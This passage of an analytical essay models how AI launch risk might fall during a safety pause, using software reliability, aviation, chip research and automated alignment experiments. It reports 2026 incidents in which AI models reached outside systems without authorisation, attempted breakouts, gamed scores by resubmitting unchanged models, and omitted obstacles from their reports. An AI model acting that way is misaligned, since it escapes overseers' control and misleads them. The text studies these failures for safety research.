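| Length of wait | Risk needed at launch if it is 25% today | Risk needed at launch if it is 50% today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Below 23.2% | Below 48.8% |
| 5 years | Below 15.4% | Below 43.7% |
| 10 years | Below 4.5% | Below 36.6% |
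| 20 years | Not worthwhile even at zero | Below 19.4% |
| 30 years | Not worthwhile even at zero | Not worthwhile even at zero |

If the risk is 25% today, it is not worth waiting more than about 12 years, even for a perfectly safe launch. With a constant death rate of 0.75% instead of 2.5%, that limit rises to about 43 years.

A developer who waits for late gains also has to be fairly confident that they will come. In the reversed schedule, waiting is no better than launching today until less than three months before the end. Suppose that after five years of waiting, either the faster progress begins as planned, or it becomes clear that it never will and the developer launches at 19.3% risk. The wait is worthwhile only if the chance of faster progress is above about 61%. The same threshold applies if the doubt is about whether a rival will force a launch at the five-year mark.

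## How risk fell over time in software, aviation and research

The arguments for early and for late gains are mostly predictions about a pause. Software testing, commercial aviation and computer-chip research have records of what happened as people worked on similar problems for years. Software is the closest match to a pause, because engineers test a finished product and must decide when to release it.

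### Why testers find the frequent faults first

A fault is a mistake in a program's code, and a failure is the incorrect behavior that results when a user's input triggers it. Suppose a program has three faults. The first causes ten failures a year, the second causes one a year, and the third causes one every ten years. Testers use the program as customers would and fix each fault the first time it causes a failure. They will almost certainly find the first fault within months, but the third has a 90% chance of remaining after a year.

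The program's expected failure rate falls from 11.1 failures a year to 0.46 after one year of testing, 0.22 after two and 0.12 after three. The first year of testing removes 96% of the failure rate, the second removes 53% of what remains and the third removes 43% of what remains after that, although the testers work equally hard throughout.

Progress on each fault is steady, because its chance of surviving falls by the same percentage every year. Progress on the whole program is front-loaded, because the remaining faults are increasingly the rare ones. If fault i causes λᵢ failures a year, the proportional rate for the whole program is

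r(t) = Σ λᵢ² · e^(−λᵢt) / Σ λᵢ · e^(−λᵢt).

This is an average of the faults' failure rates, weighted by how much each fault is still expected to contribute. The average falls over time unless all the faults have the same failure rate.

With Dai's four problems, by contrast, most of the progress came late because success required solving all of them. Failure rates add up, so fixing any fault lowers the total straight away.

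### Two standard models of software testing

Engineers use "reliability growth models" to predict how a program's failure rate will fall. In the model of Goel and Okumoto, as *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) describes it, the program has a limited expected number of faults, and each fault has the same constant chance of causing a failure. The failure rate then falls exponentially:

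λ(t) = ab · e^(−bt),

where a is the expected number of faults and b is the failure rate of each one. The proportional rate is always b, so this is steady progress.

In the model of Musa and Okumoto, the number of failures that testers have seen grows logarithmically with testing time. The failure rate is

λ(t) = λ₀/(1 + βt),

where λ₀ is the failure rate at the start and β sets how fast it falls. The proportional rate is β/(1 + βt), which falls as testing goes on, so progress is front-loaded. Each halving of the failure rate takes twice as long as the one before.

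In Goel and Okumoto's model, every repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount on average, whereas in Musa and Okumoto's, later repairs lower it by less because they remove rarer faults.

Both models turn out to be extreme cases of a formula that Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived for the British nuclear industry. They let the failure rates of the faults follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves, and obtained

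λ(t) = λ₀/(1 + βt)^(α+1).

A large α means the faults are nearly equally frequent, and an α close to zero means their frequencies are spread very widely. The table shows how much of the initial failure rate remains if testing halves it in the first year.

| Spread of fault frequencies | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Goel and Okumoto) | 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
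| Moderate (α = 1) | 50% | 30% | 11% | 4% |
| Very wide (Musa and Okumoto) | 50% | 33% | 17% | 9% |

After one year of testing, nobody could tell from the total reduction which row applied. After ten years, the failure rate in the bottom row would be almost a hundred times the rate in the top row.

Some projects follow neither model. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing using Fault Tolerance* (2009) reports that Ohba observed an S-shaped curve of faults found and attributed it to faults that depend on one another. In a typical version of his model, testers find 26% of the faults in the first year, 45% of the remainder in the second and 51% of the remainder in the third, so the share of remaining faults they find rises each year. This shape usually appears when engineers plot faults against calendar time instead of the program's running time. A pause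 also passes in calendar time, so a slow start to testing could delay the gains from a pause even if the first hours of testing were the most productive.

### How widely real faults vary

In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM published an analysis of defects in the company's software. About a third of them were so rare that a single user would encounter each one only about once in 5,000 years. Most of the benefit of fixing defects in advance came from a relatively small number of frequent defects, which users found early in the software's life.

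Adams also found that repairs sometimes introduced new errors. Once a program had been in use for hundreds of months, the typical user was better off leaving most newly discovered defects alone until they caused trouble. Late repairs in a long testing period could therefore do more harm than good, which none of the models above allows for.

In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield cite earlier research suggesting that the logarithms of fault frequencies follow a bell curve, so the frequencies themselves can differ by large factors. Together with Adams's data, this evidence favours front-loaded models over Goel and Okumoto's.

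A wide spread does not reveal how many rare faults remain, however. In their first paper, Bishop and Bloomfield worked out how unreliable a program could still be if nobody knew how frequent its faults were. A fault with failure rate λ survives t years of use with probability e^(−λt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is λ · e^(−λt). Testers have probably removed the very frequent faults, and the very rare ones contribute little. The largest contribution comes from a fault with λ = 1/t, and it equals 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. A program that started with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most

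N/(et).

A program with 100 faults could still fail up to 3.7 times a year after ten years of use, and up to 0.37 times a year after a hundred. Lowering this guaranteed limit tenfold takes ten times as much use. The limit can also fall while the program stays almost the same. If each of the 100 faults caused a failure once every 5,000 years on average, ten years of testing would probably find none of them.

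The result assumes that engineers fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure, that repairs do not affect other faults, and that people use the program in the same way throughout. If engineers need to see d failures before they can diagnose a fault, the bound becomes d times as high. This could matter a lot for AI systems, because developers can rarely trace bad behaviour to one faulty line.

### How well the curves fit

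Engineers often fit several models to a project's failure data and choose the one that fits best, as *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) explains. Bishop and Bloomfield say these models tend to work in the short term but predict poorly over periods many times longer than the testing so far.

They tested their own bound on several sets of data, including one from an experiment in which three versions of the same program contained 31 different faults. Most of the times between failures were longer than the bound. The only one that was far shorter came from a fault that engineers had introduced while making a repair.

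Another data set came from a telephone exchange called Tropico-R, whose failure rate started at about one a day. A version of the bound that used this starting rate predicted later rates of about one a year to within a factor of three. Over long periods, the rate it predicts falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, as in Musa and Okumoto's model. The data are therefore consistent with the failure rate falling fastest at the start, over a very large improvement in reliability.

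The exchange seemed more reliable during nine months of testing than it was in early operation. Bishop and Bloomfield think the tests probably did not match real use. Reliability also dipped after years of operation, apparently because newly installed exchanges had different configurations that triggered undiscovered faults. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) writes that one of the main problems with reliability testing is that a result holds only for a particular pattern of use.

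Launching an AI system would change how it is used far more than installing another telephone exchange did. A steep fall in failures during a pause might therefore mainly mean that researchers had found the faults their own tests tended to trigger.

### When to stop testing and release

A company that tests software for longer pays its testers for longer, and in return customers suffer fewer failures. Suppose testing costs w a year, and every yearly failure that remains at release will cost K over the product's life. If the company releases after t years, its total cost is

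w · t + K · λ(t).

This is lowest when

r(t) · K · λ(t) = w.

The left side is the expected loss that another year of testing would remove at the current pace, and the right side is what that year would cost. The stopping rule for a pause has the same form when the background hazard h is the pause's only downside: r · p(t) = h · (1 − p(t)). Launch risk p replaces the expected loss Kλ, and the background hazard replaces the testing budget. The factor 1 − p has no counterpart in the software rule, because testers cost the same whether or not the release goes well.

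The table shows how front-loading affects the release date under this rule. In the example, a program starts with 100 failures a year, and testing halves that rate in the first year. Each failure costs $50,000, and customers will use the program for five years without further repairs, so K is $250,000.

| Cost of a year's testing | Best release with steady progress | Best release with front-loaded progress |
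|---|---|---|
| $4 million | After 2.1 years, at 23 failures a year | After 1.5 years, at 40 failures a year |
| $1 million | After 4.1 years, at 5.8 failures a year | After 4.0 years, at 20 failures a year |
| $250,000 | After 6.1 years, at 1.4 failures a year | After 9.0 years, at 10 failures a year |

Front-loading shortens testing when delay costs a lot and lengthens it when delay costs little, but customers get a less reliable program in every case. Bostrom's schedule likewise gave either a short pause or a very long one, depending on how much is lost by waiting.

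A software company can usually repair its product after release, so before release it needs to find only the faults that would be expensive before they could be fixed. A developer whose launch could kill everyone has to find the fatal faults before launch. The formula still applies, but the loss from a bad release is far larger.

### Aviation: a steady fall for half a century

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT measured how likely an airline passenger is to die each time they board a flight. MIT News gives their results by period in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

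| Period | Death risk per boarding | Deaths per 100 million boardings | Fall per year since the previous period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | 286 | |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 133 | 7.3% |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 77 | 5.4% |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 37 | 7.0% |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 13 | 10.2% |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 7 | 7.1% |

The proportional rate at which risk fell shows no lasting decline, and it was highest between the fourth and fifth periods. In absolute terms, the improvement shrank from 152 deaths avoided per 100 million boardings between the first two periods to about 5 between the last two, so on an ordinary chart nearly all of the progress would seem to have come at the start. Barnett remarks that the risk has kept halving about every ten years, though people might expect it to reach a level below which it can't fall.

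Newer figures are less clear. The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026) reports one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025, so the rate fell by about 5% a year. IATA's measure of "fatality risk" weights each accident by the share of people on board who died. In its *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), the five-year average of this measure fell from 0.21 per million flights in 2016 to 0.12 in 2019, and was still 0.12 in 2025.

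Progress may have slowed since 2019, but there are too few crashes to be sure. With about six fatal accidents a year, chance alone could easily move a five-year total of 30 up or down by five or six. The yearly fatality risk was 0.03 in 2023 and 0.17 in 2025, when two accidents caused more than three-quarters of the deaths on board. Calder's *How safe was air travel in 2025?* cites a different review, by the consultancy To70, that counted only accidents to passenger flights. It found that the fatal accident rate improved in 2025, from about one in five million flights to one in seven million.

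Even with a recent slowdown, aviation's safety record is a strong counterexample to the idea that easy safety gains always run out quickly. Barnett suggests that collision-avoidance systems, extensive training and the work of safety agencies contributed to the improvement. However, according to an earlier MIT News report, he was measuring the trend and did not explain its causes.

The growth of air traffic might partly explain aviation's steady progress. *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* describes a model for equipment testing in which the cumulative failure rate falls by the same percentage whenever total testing time doubles. If testing continues at a constant pace, the rate falls fastest at the start. But if the cumulative number of flights doubles every ten years, the same model gives an equal percentage fall every decade. Aviation could therefore have made steady progress despite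 diminishing returns to experience, because experience accumulated faster and faster.

Part of the global improvement may also come from countries adopting safety measures already developed elsewhere. In 2018–2022, the death risk was about one in 80 million boardings in the two safest groups of countries. In the rest of the world, it was 36.5 times the safest group's level. Copying known measures could keep the global average falling for years after new ideas became scarce, although Barnett says the leading countries have kept improving too.

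The aviation record applies only partly to an AI pause. The industry became safer by flying passengers and investigating the crashes, but a pause keeps the AI system out of general use. The record also covers many generations of aircraft over fifty years, whereas researchers in a pause might have one system for a few months. A new design can also bring new dangers, as the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 showed.

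Bostrom's basic rule favours launching at any risk below about 25%. Under that rule, a pause would not be justified for a project that started at 20% risk, even if the risk would fall steadily for fifty years at aviation's rate of 7% a year.

### Chips: steady progress from a growing workforce

The number of transistors that fit on a computer chip has doubled roughly every two years since the early 1970s, a trend known as Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The study also covered other industries, products and firms, and found research effort rising and research productivity falling throughout.

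They separate growth into two factors:

growth = number of researchers × research productivity.

If the number of researchers rises 18-fold while chip density keeps growing at the same rate, the average researcher contributes one-eighteenth as much to that rate. The chart of chip density doesn't show this fall because it is still a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

By a rough calculation, each doubling would have taken longer than the last without the extra researchers. Over about 44 years there would be 22 doublings, and an 18-fold increase means that each took about 14% more research than the one before. If the first doubling takes two years and the team never grows, the tenth takes about six and a half years, and all ten take about 39 years instead of 20.

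These returns diminish fairly slowly. If each halving of launch risk also took 14% more research than the last, a team of fixed size that needed 12 months for the first halving would need about 14 months for the second and 16 for the third. Progress slows much more abruptly in Bostrom's schedule, from 25% a year to 5%. The chip record supports the claim that problems get harder, but gives little support for a slowdown that large within a couple of years.

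Chip density is a weak guide to safety because manufacturers can measure it precisely, and each improvement gives them something to sell, which helps pay for more research. A developer that keeps its best system off the market gives up that income, so it may struggle to expand its safety team during a long pause. But copies of an AI system could expand research effort as much in months as the chip industry did in decades.

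### What decided the shape

In software, how quickly testing lowers the failure rate depends on how widely the faults vary in frequency and how many of the frequent ones testers have already found. If the failure rate follows Musa and Okumoto's curve, and testing removes 50%, 33% and 25% of the remaining rate in the first three years, it will remove only 20%, 17% and 14% in the first three years of a pause that begins then. If developers have already tested earlier versions thoroughly, the pause may start on the flatter part of the curve.

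Growing effort can offset diminishing returns. Inputs grew in both aviation and chip research, so their steady trends do not show what a fixed team would have achieved.

Researchers in a pause can increase testing by running many copies of the system at once. A fault that occurs on average once in 5,000 years of running a single copy would appear about 200 times a year across a million copies in general use. If researchers ran 10,000 copies during the pause, they would have a 15% chance of seeing the fault within a month and an 86% chance within a year, so the later months add a great deal to the chance of finding a fault this rare.

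That calculation assumes that copies in the laboratory face the same situations as copies in general use. A fault that occurs only in long-running projects, or only when the system has real power to act, might never appear in the tests, however many copies the researchers ran.

Finally, people can learn from a failure only if they survive it. Software companies and airlines have been able to release their products, watch what goes wrong and fix it, though some crashes killed many people. Nobody could do that after an AI launch that killed everyone. Adrian Young, who wrote the To70 review, says that aviation now has so few accidents that it needs to learn from their precursors. Researchers in a pause would also depend on precursors, and could make early progress only if milder versions of the dangerous failures appeared often enough in the laboratory to study.

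## What AI safety work so far shows about the shape of progress

No developer has gone through a full pause phase, so nobody has measured how launch risk falls during one. The partial evidence comes from AI agents that spent up to two days at a time fixing faults in small models, from research since 2013 on a weakness of image classifiers, and from several interruptions at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

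### Ten known faults and 48 hours

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do safety research by themselves. It covered ten faults that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a model's training). For each fault, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a small open model for up to 48 hours.

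Four other agents first surveyed the published research. Each of the five research agents then read the survey and the results so far, chose a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. A monitoring agent checked the code against a set of rules, including a ban on copying behaviour from a stronger model. If the code passed, the research agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one high-end GPU. A separate program scored the result, and the research agent moved on to its next idea. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault. At about $4 an hour for each agent, a full run cost less than $1,000 in AI labour.

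The score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed:

share closed = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline).

If training raises a model's rate of honest answers from 60% to 90%, it has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. A quarter of the measured failures remain, equivalent to halving them twice. The score can therefore be read as a kind of risk curve for a single fault, although it describes behaviour on benchmarks. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks per fault, so a method scored zero if at least one benchmark did not improve.

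Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. For only four of the faults did any human idea score above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, and the average for those four was 8.6 hours.

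The contest was rather unequal because the agents, unlike the people, could revise their methods after seeing the scores. The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human ideas they are compared with. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human ideas closed 20% on average, but the agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

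### Why a flattening record proves little

For each fault, Chen and colleagues plot the best score reached after each successive method the agents tried. They describe the climb as steady. The main paper does not estimate what share of the remaining gap the agents closed in each successive period, which would show whether progress was steady or front-loaded.

A line showing the best score so far will also tend to flatten even if nobody learns anything. Suppose every method's score were an independent draw from the same distribution. The chance that the nth method beat all the earlier ones would be 1/n. A run of 150 methods would set about 5.6 records on average, 3.3 of them in the first 15 attempts. The graph would show a burst of records followed by a long slowdown, even though the agents' research ability never changed.

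The real agents probably did learn. Their later methods tended to score higher, and when Chen and colleagues prevented the agents working on sycophancy from reading one another's results, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though each figure comes from a single run. Part of the climb therefore seems to come from accumulated knowledge and part from the luck of many attempts.

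Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates the final result. Some agents tried to exploit this noise. Monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score.

A run could also end early if scores stopped improving. This saves money, but it would miss any gains after a long flat stretch, which might occur if one discovery depended on another. The experiment was therefore much better suited to finding early gains than late ones.

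A second experiment is closer to what a developer might do in a pause. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65% of the gap across all ten faults combined. The researchers measured this with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke misbehaviour in another. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

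This comparison does not establish diminishing returns, even though Anthropic's far larger effort left only a fifth fewer failures than Sonnet 5 did. Anthropic's training had to deal with much more than these ten faults, while Sonnet 5 was working specifically to improve this measure. Nobody knows what Sonnet 5 would have achieved in another 60 hours. If it had continued at the same proportional rate, it would have closed 88% of the gap and easily passed the released model.

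### Where the quick gains came from

The agents mostly used methods that other people had invented. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published technique. On power seeking, 95% involved preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In single runs on sycophancy, leaving out the survey of earlier research reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%.

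This fits the idea that a pause might start with a burst of progress because researchers have a backlog of untested methods. The agents worked through such a backlog very quickly, but they did not clearly run out of good ideas when they couldn't use it. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another AI model judged sufficiently novel. The best of these did at least as well on the benchmarks the agents were optimising. On Petri, which the agents had not optimised for, it did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

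The methods generalized fairly well. For all ten faults, the top method improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also helped when Chen and colleagues applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, training each one afresh. They did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive later training on other tasks, which is common before a launch.

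As a side effect, the models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults. The check on general abilities was too imprecise to reject drops of that size. A developer would have to spend part of a pause repairing such damage, and the 48-hour scores do not include that time.

Chen and colleagues expect this kind of research to slow down as tests take longer, even if there are still ideas to try. They could test a method in about half an hour of training, but some failures may appear only after an AI agent has been working for days. Their five agents tested 150 methods in 48 hours, so each agent finished one about every 1.6 hours. If every test took three days instead, the same five agents would need three months to test 150 methods.

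Developers would probably first fix the faults that are quick to test. Progress could then be fastest at the start even if the faults that take longer to test were no harder to understand. The work could also look complete before it was, if nobody had yet built tests for failures that take days to appear.

Some of the most important work has no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes many vague tasks whose results people cannot easily check. Automated research on these tasks could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. In that case, measured risk would fall quickly while launch risk stayed the same.

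Related work from 2026 strengthens the case that agents can produce useful safety research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reports that an automated agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks more than methods that did not adapt to the results. The agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) outperformed people at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. I think all this is decent evidence that the first days of a pause could bring progress on faults that are already well understood, but it is hardly any evidence about the sixth month.

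### Seven years of work on one weakness

Research on adversarial robustness has a much longer record. An image classifier can mistake a cat for a truck after a change to the picture too slight for a person to notice. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures how well classifiers resist such changes on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. Its standard attacks can change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range.

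The table follows leading methods by the year they appeared. The last column is calculated from the error rates.

| Year | Pictures classified correctly under attack | Error rate | Fall in error per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.0% | 56.0% | |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 40.5% | 15% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 34.1% | 16% |
| 2023 | 70.7% | 29.3% | 5% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 26.3% | 10% |

The error rate fell by about 15% a year until 2020 and by about 6% a year from then until 2024, so progress was front-loaded in the strict sense. A lack of effort does not seem to explain the slowdown, because later teams used much larger models and millions of computer-generated training pictures.

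Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who set the last record in the table, also studied how robustness grows with model size and training data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Perception Studies*, they predicted that it would rise slowly and level off at about 90%. In the researchers' small test, people also seemed to level off near 90%, because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label is no longer right.

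If a tenth of the pictures are impossible to classify correctly, counting only the avoidable errors would be fairer. Those fell by about 19% a year up to 2020 and 9% a year afterwards. This is still a slowdown, but a gentler one than in Bostrom's schedule, where the yearly rate drops from 70% to 25% to 5% within 16 months. Robustness researchers worked for three years before their rate of progress roughly halved, and they kept making gains afterwards.

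Some of the field's early progress was also an illusion. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, examined nine newly published defences and broke six completely and a seventh partly. These defences had stopped the usual attacks without making the classifiers robust. If researchers made the same mistake in a pause, progress would look fast at the start and be revised down later.

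The comparison is limited because it rests on a single problem that many teams worked on with successive systems, and the benchmark for that problem has no known link to catastrophe. A pause phase would involve many problems in one system, and some of them might be much easier.

### The interruptions of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe its first response. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers its own pause and an earlier freeze in April. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils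 New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) give the dates of OpenAI's decisions in the autumn.

Most of the interruptions affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. The tasks and their scoring rules make up a "training environment".

| What stopped | For how long | What the company did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to Anthropic's training environments | About a month, from April | Rebuilt the software behind them and checked every environment |
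| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer | Improved isolation and extended monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | Used smaller runs to check behaviour and safeguards |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, and longer for some | Built a system to detect and block escape attempts |
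| Training of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 | Had AI agents attack its research systems, then fixed the flaws they found |
| Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled, with a successor nearly two months later | Prepared GPT-6.2 Astra |

Neither company has published week-by-week measurements of risk during any of these interruptions, but OpenAI did publish comparisons between models. In jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In a simulated security exercise, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did.

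These figures don't isolate the effect of the two-week halt. Astra and Sol are different models, and OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which changed the earliest stages of training. The halt may have helped, but the same improvement could have appeared without it.

Anthropic's figures have the same limitation. While assessing its own incidents, Anthropic simulated the most worrying one. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, versus about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that better training environments explain part of the general improvement. It is also cautious about the result because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated.

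The April freeze comes closest to showing what a period set aside for repairs can find. Anthropic had been producing training environments faster than it could check them. That month, staff flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or scoring rules that a model could cheat. They allowed each one back into use only after fixing it.

When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments with such faults, the model became willing to break out of its simulated test system and attack other systems. The company does not say how many faults staff found in the first week and how many in the last. It admits that some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings.

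The way work resumed is weak evidence that progress is fastest at the start. After its incident, OpenAI restored a limited way of running code "fairly quickly", then went through the remaining projects one by one, and a significant number were still on hold in mid-August. By August 31, Anthropic had restarted most of its reinforcement learning, but some environments were waiting for human review and others for better detection software. Both companies apparently got through much of the work early, and the rest went more slowly. However, the number of restarted projects is a poor measure of how much risk has fallen.

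A search for past incidents shows a similar pattern more clearly. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records of tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It found a fourth in records that the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million records, over 3,000 times as many as in the first scan, and found no others of similar severity.

Anthropic had looked first where incidents were most likely, so the later search was bound to find fewer. This is an example of steeply diminishing returns, but only for finding more cases of a known problem. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed behaviour this severe.

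OpenAI had a similar surprise with a model built for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use inside the company revealed new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. This supports Bostrom's view that researchers learn things from a real system that they could not learn from its predecessors. It also suggests that they learn some of these things only by using the system, which a strict pause might prevent.

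In September, OpenAI halted training again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Teams of AI agents then tried to break out of the company's research systems. They found previously unknown flaws, escaped isolated environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed after 11 days.

That was a lot of useful work in a short time, and it illustrates how AI labour could speed up the start of a pause. Outsiders have less reason to be confident about how much risk remained. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found several more weaknesses in a separate review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

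### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest of these cases to a pause phase, because the company had a finished model and kept it out of general use. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised task or at telling users what work it had done. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17.

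The results of the delay look mixed. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model and a smaller one released with it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But both were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, which is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. They also resisted jailbreaks less well at first, so OpenAI adjusted their refusals.

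Mowshowitz thinks that unchanged scores mean safety is falling behind, because the tasks are getting harder and the tests less trustworthy. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. Another reading is that two months of work kept risk roughly level while the model became more capable. The published comparison is with GPT-6 rather than the cancelled GPT-6.1, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the delay improved on GPT-6.1.

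In Bostrom's pause phase, researchers work on one system whose capabilities stay roughly fixed, or rise only as part of careful testing. Here OpenAI replaced the system, so any progress on safety is hard to separate from the new model's extra abilities and dangers. Customers could also keep using the earlier Astra throughout. The other interruptions are further from the pause Bostrom describes, because the companies mostly stopped training and spent the time containing their models. None of these systems was the AGI whose launch he has in mind.

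The interruptions were also too short to test his main claim. He expects progress to slow after an opening burst of 3.6 months, but the longest delay with a clear start and end lasted about two months. At his opening rate of 70% a year, an 11-day pause would remove less than 4% of the launch risk, and a two-month pause about 18%.

### Greenblatt's estimates for different amounts of time

There is so little direct evidence that expert judgement might seem a useful substitute. Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, under his plans for different levels of political will. He put the risk at 7% under Plan A, which allows about ten years for safety work, and at 75% under Plan E, a scenario in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort and the main task is to build political will.

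The difference is very large, but Plan A would probably also bring more researchers and stronger institutions, which could lower the risk on the first day. How much of the reduction comes from the ten years depends on that first-day risk. If it were still 75%, safety work would have to remove about 21% of the remaining risk every year to reach 7%. If the cooperation behind Plan A had already lowered the risk to 30%, about 14% a year would be enough. If it had lowered the risk to 10%, the ten years would remove only three percentage points.

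The estimates also don't show the shape of progress, because steady, front-loaded and back-loaded progress can all fit the same two numbers. It would be more informative to ask Greenblatt and other experts what the risk would be if the system launched after one, two, five or ten years, with Plan A's institutions, staff and computing power the same in each case.

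## How to tell front-loaded from steady progress while a pause is running

The interruptions of 2026 were too short to reveal a slowdown. In a longer pause, researchers could estimate launch risk every month and plot it on a logarithmic scale. Steady progress would give a straight downward line. The line would start steep and then flatten if progress were front-loaded, and would get steeper if progress were back-loaded.

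### Why the first months cannot settle it

In Bostrom's schedule, progress slows from 70% to 25% a year after 3.6 months. The table compares this with progress that stays at 70%.

| Time since the pause began | Initial risk left under Bostrom's schedule | Initial risk left if 70% a year lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 70% | 70% |
| 6 months | 66% | 55% |
| 1 year | 57% | 30% |
| 1.3 years | 52% | 21% |

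The two lines are identical for the first 3.6 months, so even a perfect measurement could not tell them apart during that time. Under the basic stopping rule, a project that starts at 5% risk and follows Bostrom's schedule should launch after 3.6 months, at 3.5% risk. If the fast progress were going to last, the project should wait nearly six months more and launch at about 2%. The coming slowdown is what justifies launching at 3.6 months, but no one could have observed it by then.

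Suppose the developer could find out whether progress has slowed by waiting two more months. If it has slowed, the extra wait lowers people's expected remaining life by about 3 years. If it has not, continuing the pause until the best launch date raises it by about 5.5 years. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the developer thinks the chance that fast progress will last is above about 37%.

But two months would probably not be enough. Suppose auditors find 100 failures in a fixed number of test sessions on the first day, and the count then falls in proportion to launch risk. After six months they should expect 66 failures under Bostrom's schedule and 55 under steady progress, but chance could easily move either count by seven or eight. A count of 66 would be only about three times as likely under Bostrom's schedule as under steady progress. After a year they should expect 57 and 30, and a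 count of 57 would be more than ten thousand times as likely under Bostrom's schedule.

A milder slowdown takes longer to detect. If progress fell from 70% to 50% a year instead of to 25%, auditors should expect 43 failures after a year, and a count of 43 would favour a slowdown over steady progress by only about twelve to one.

### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

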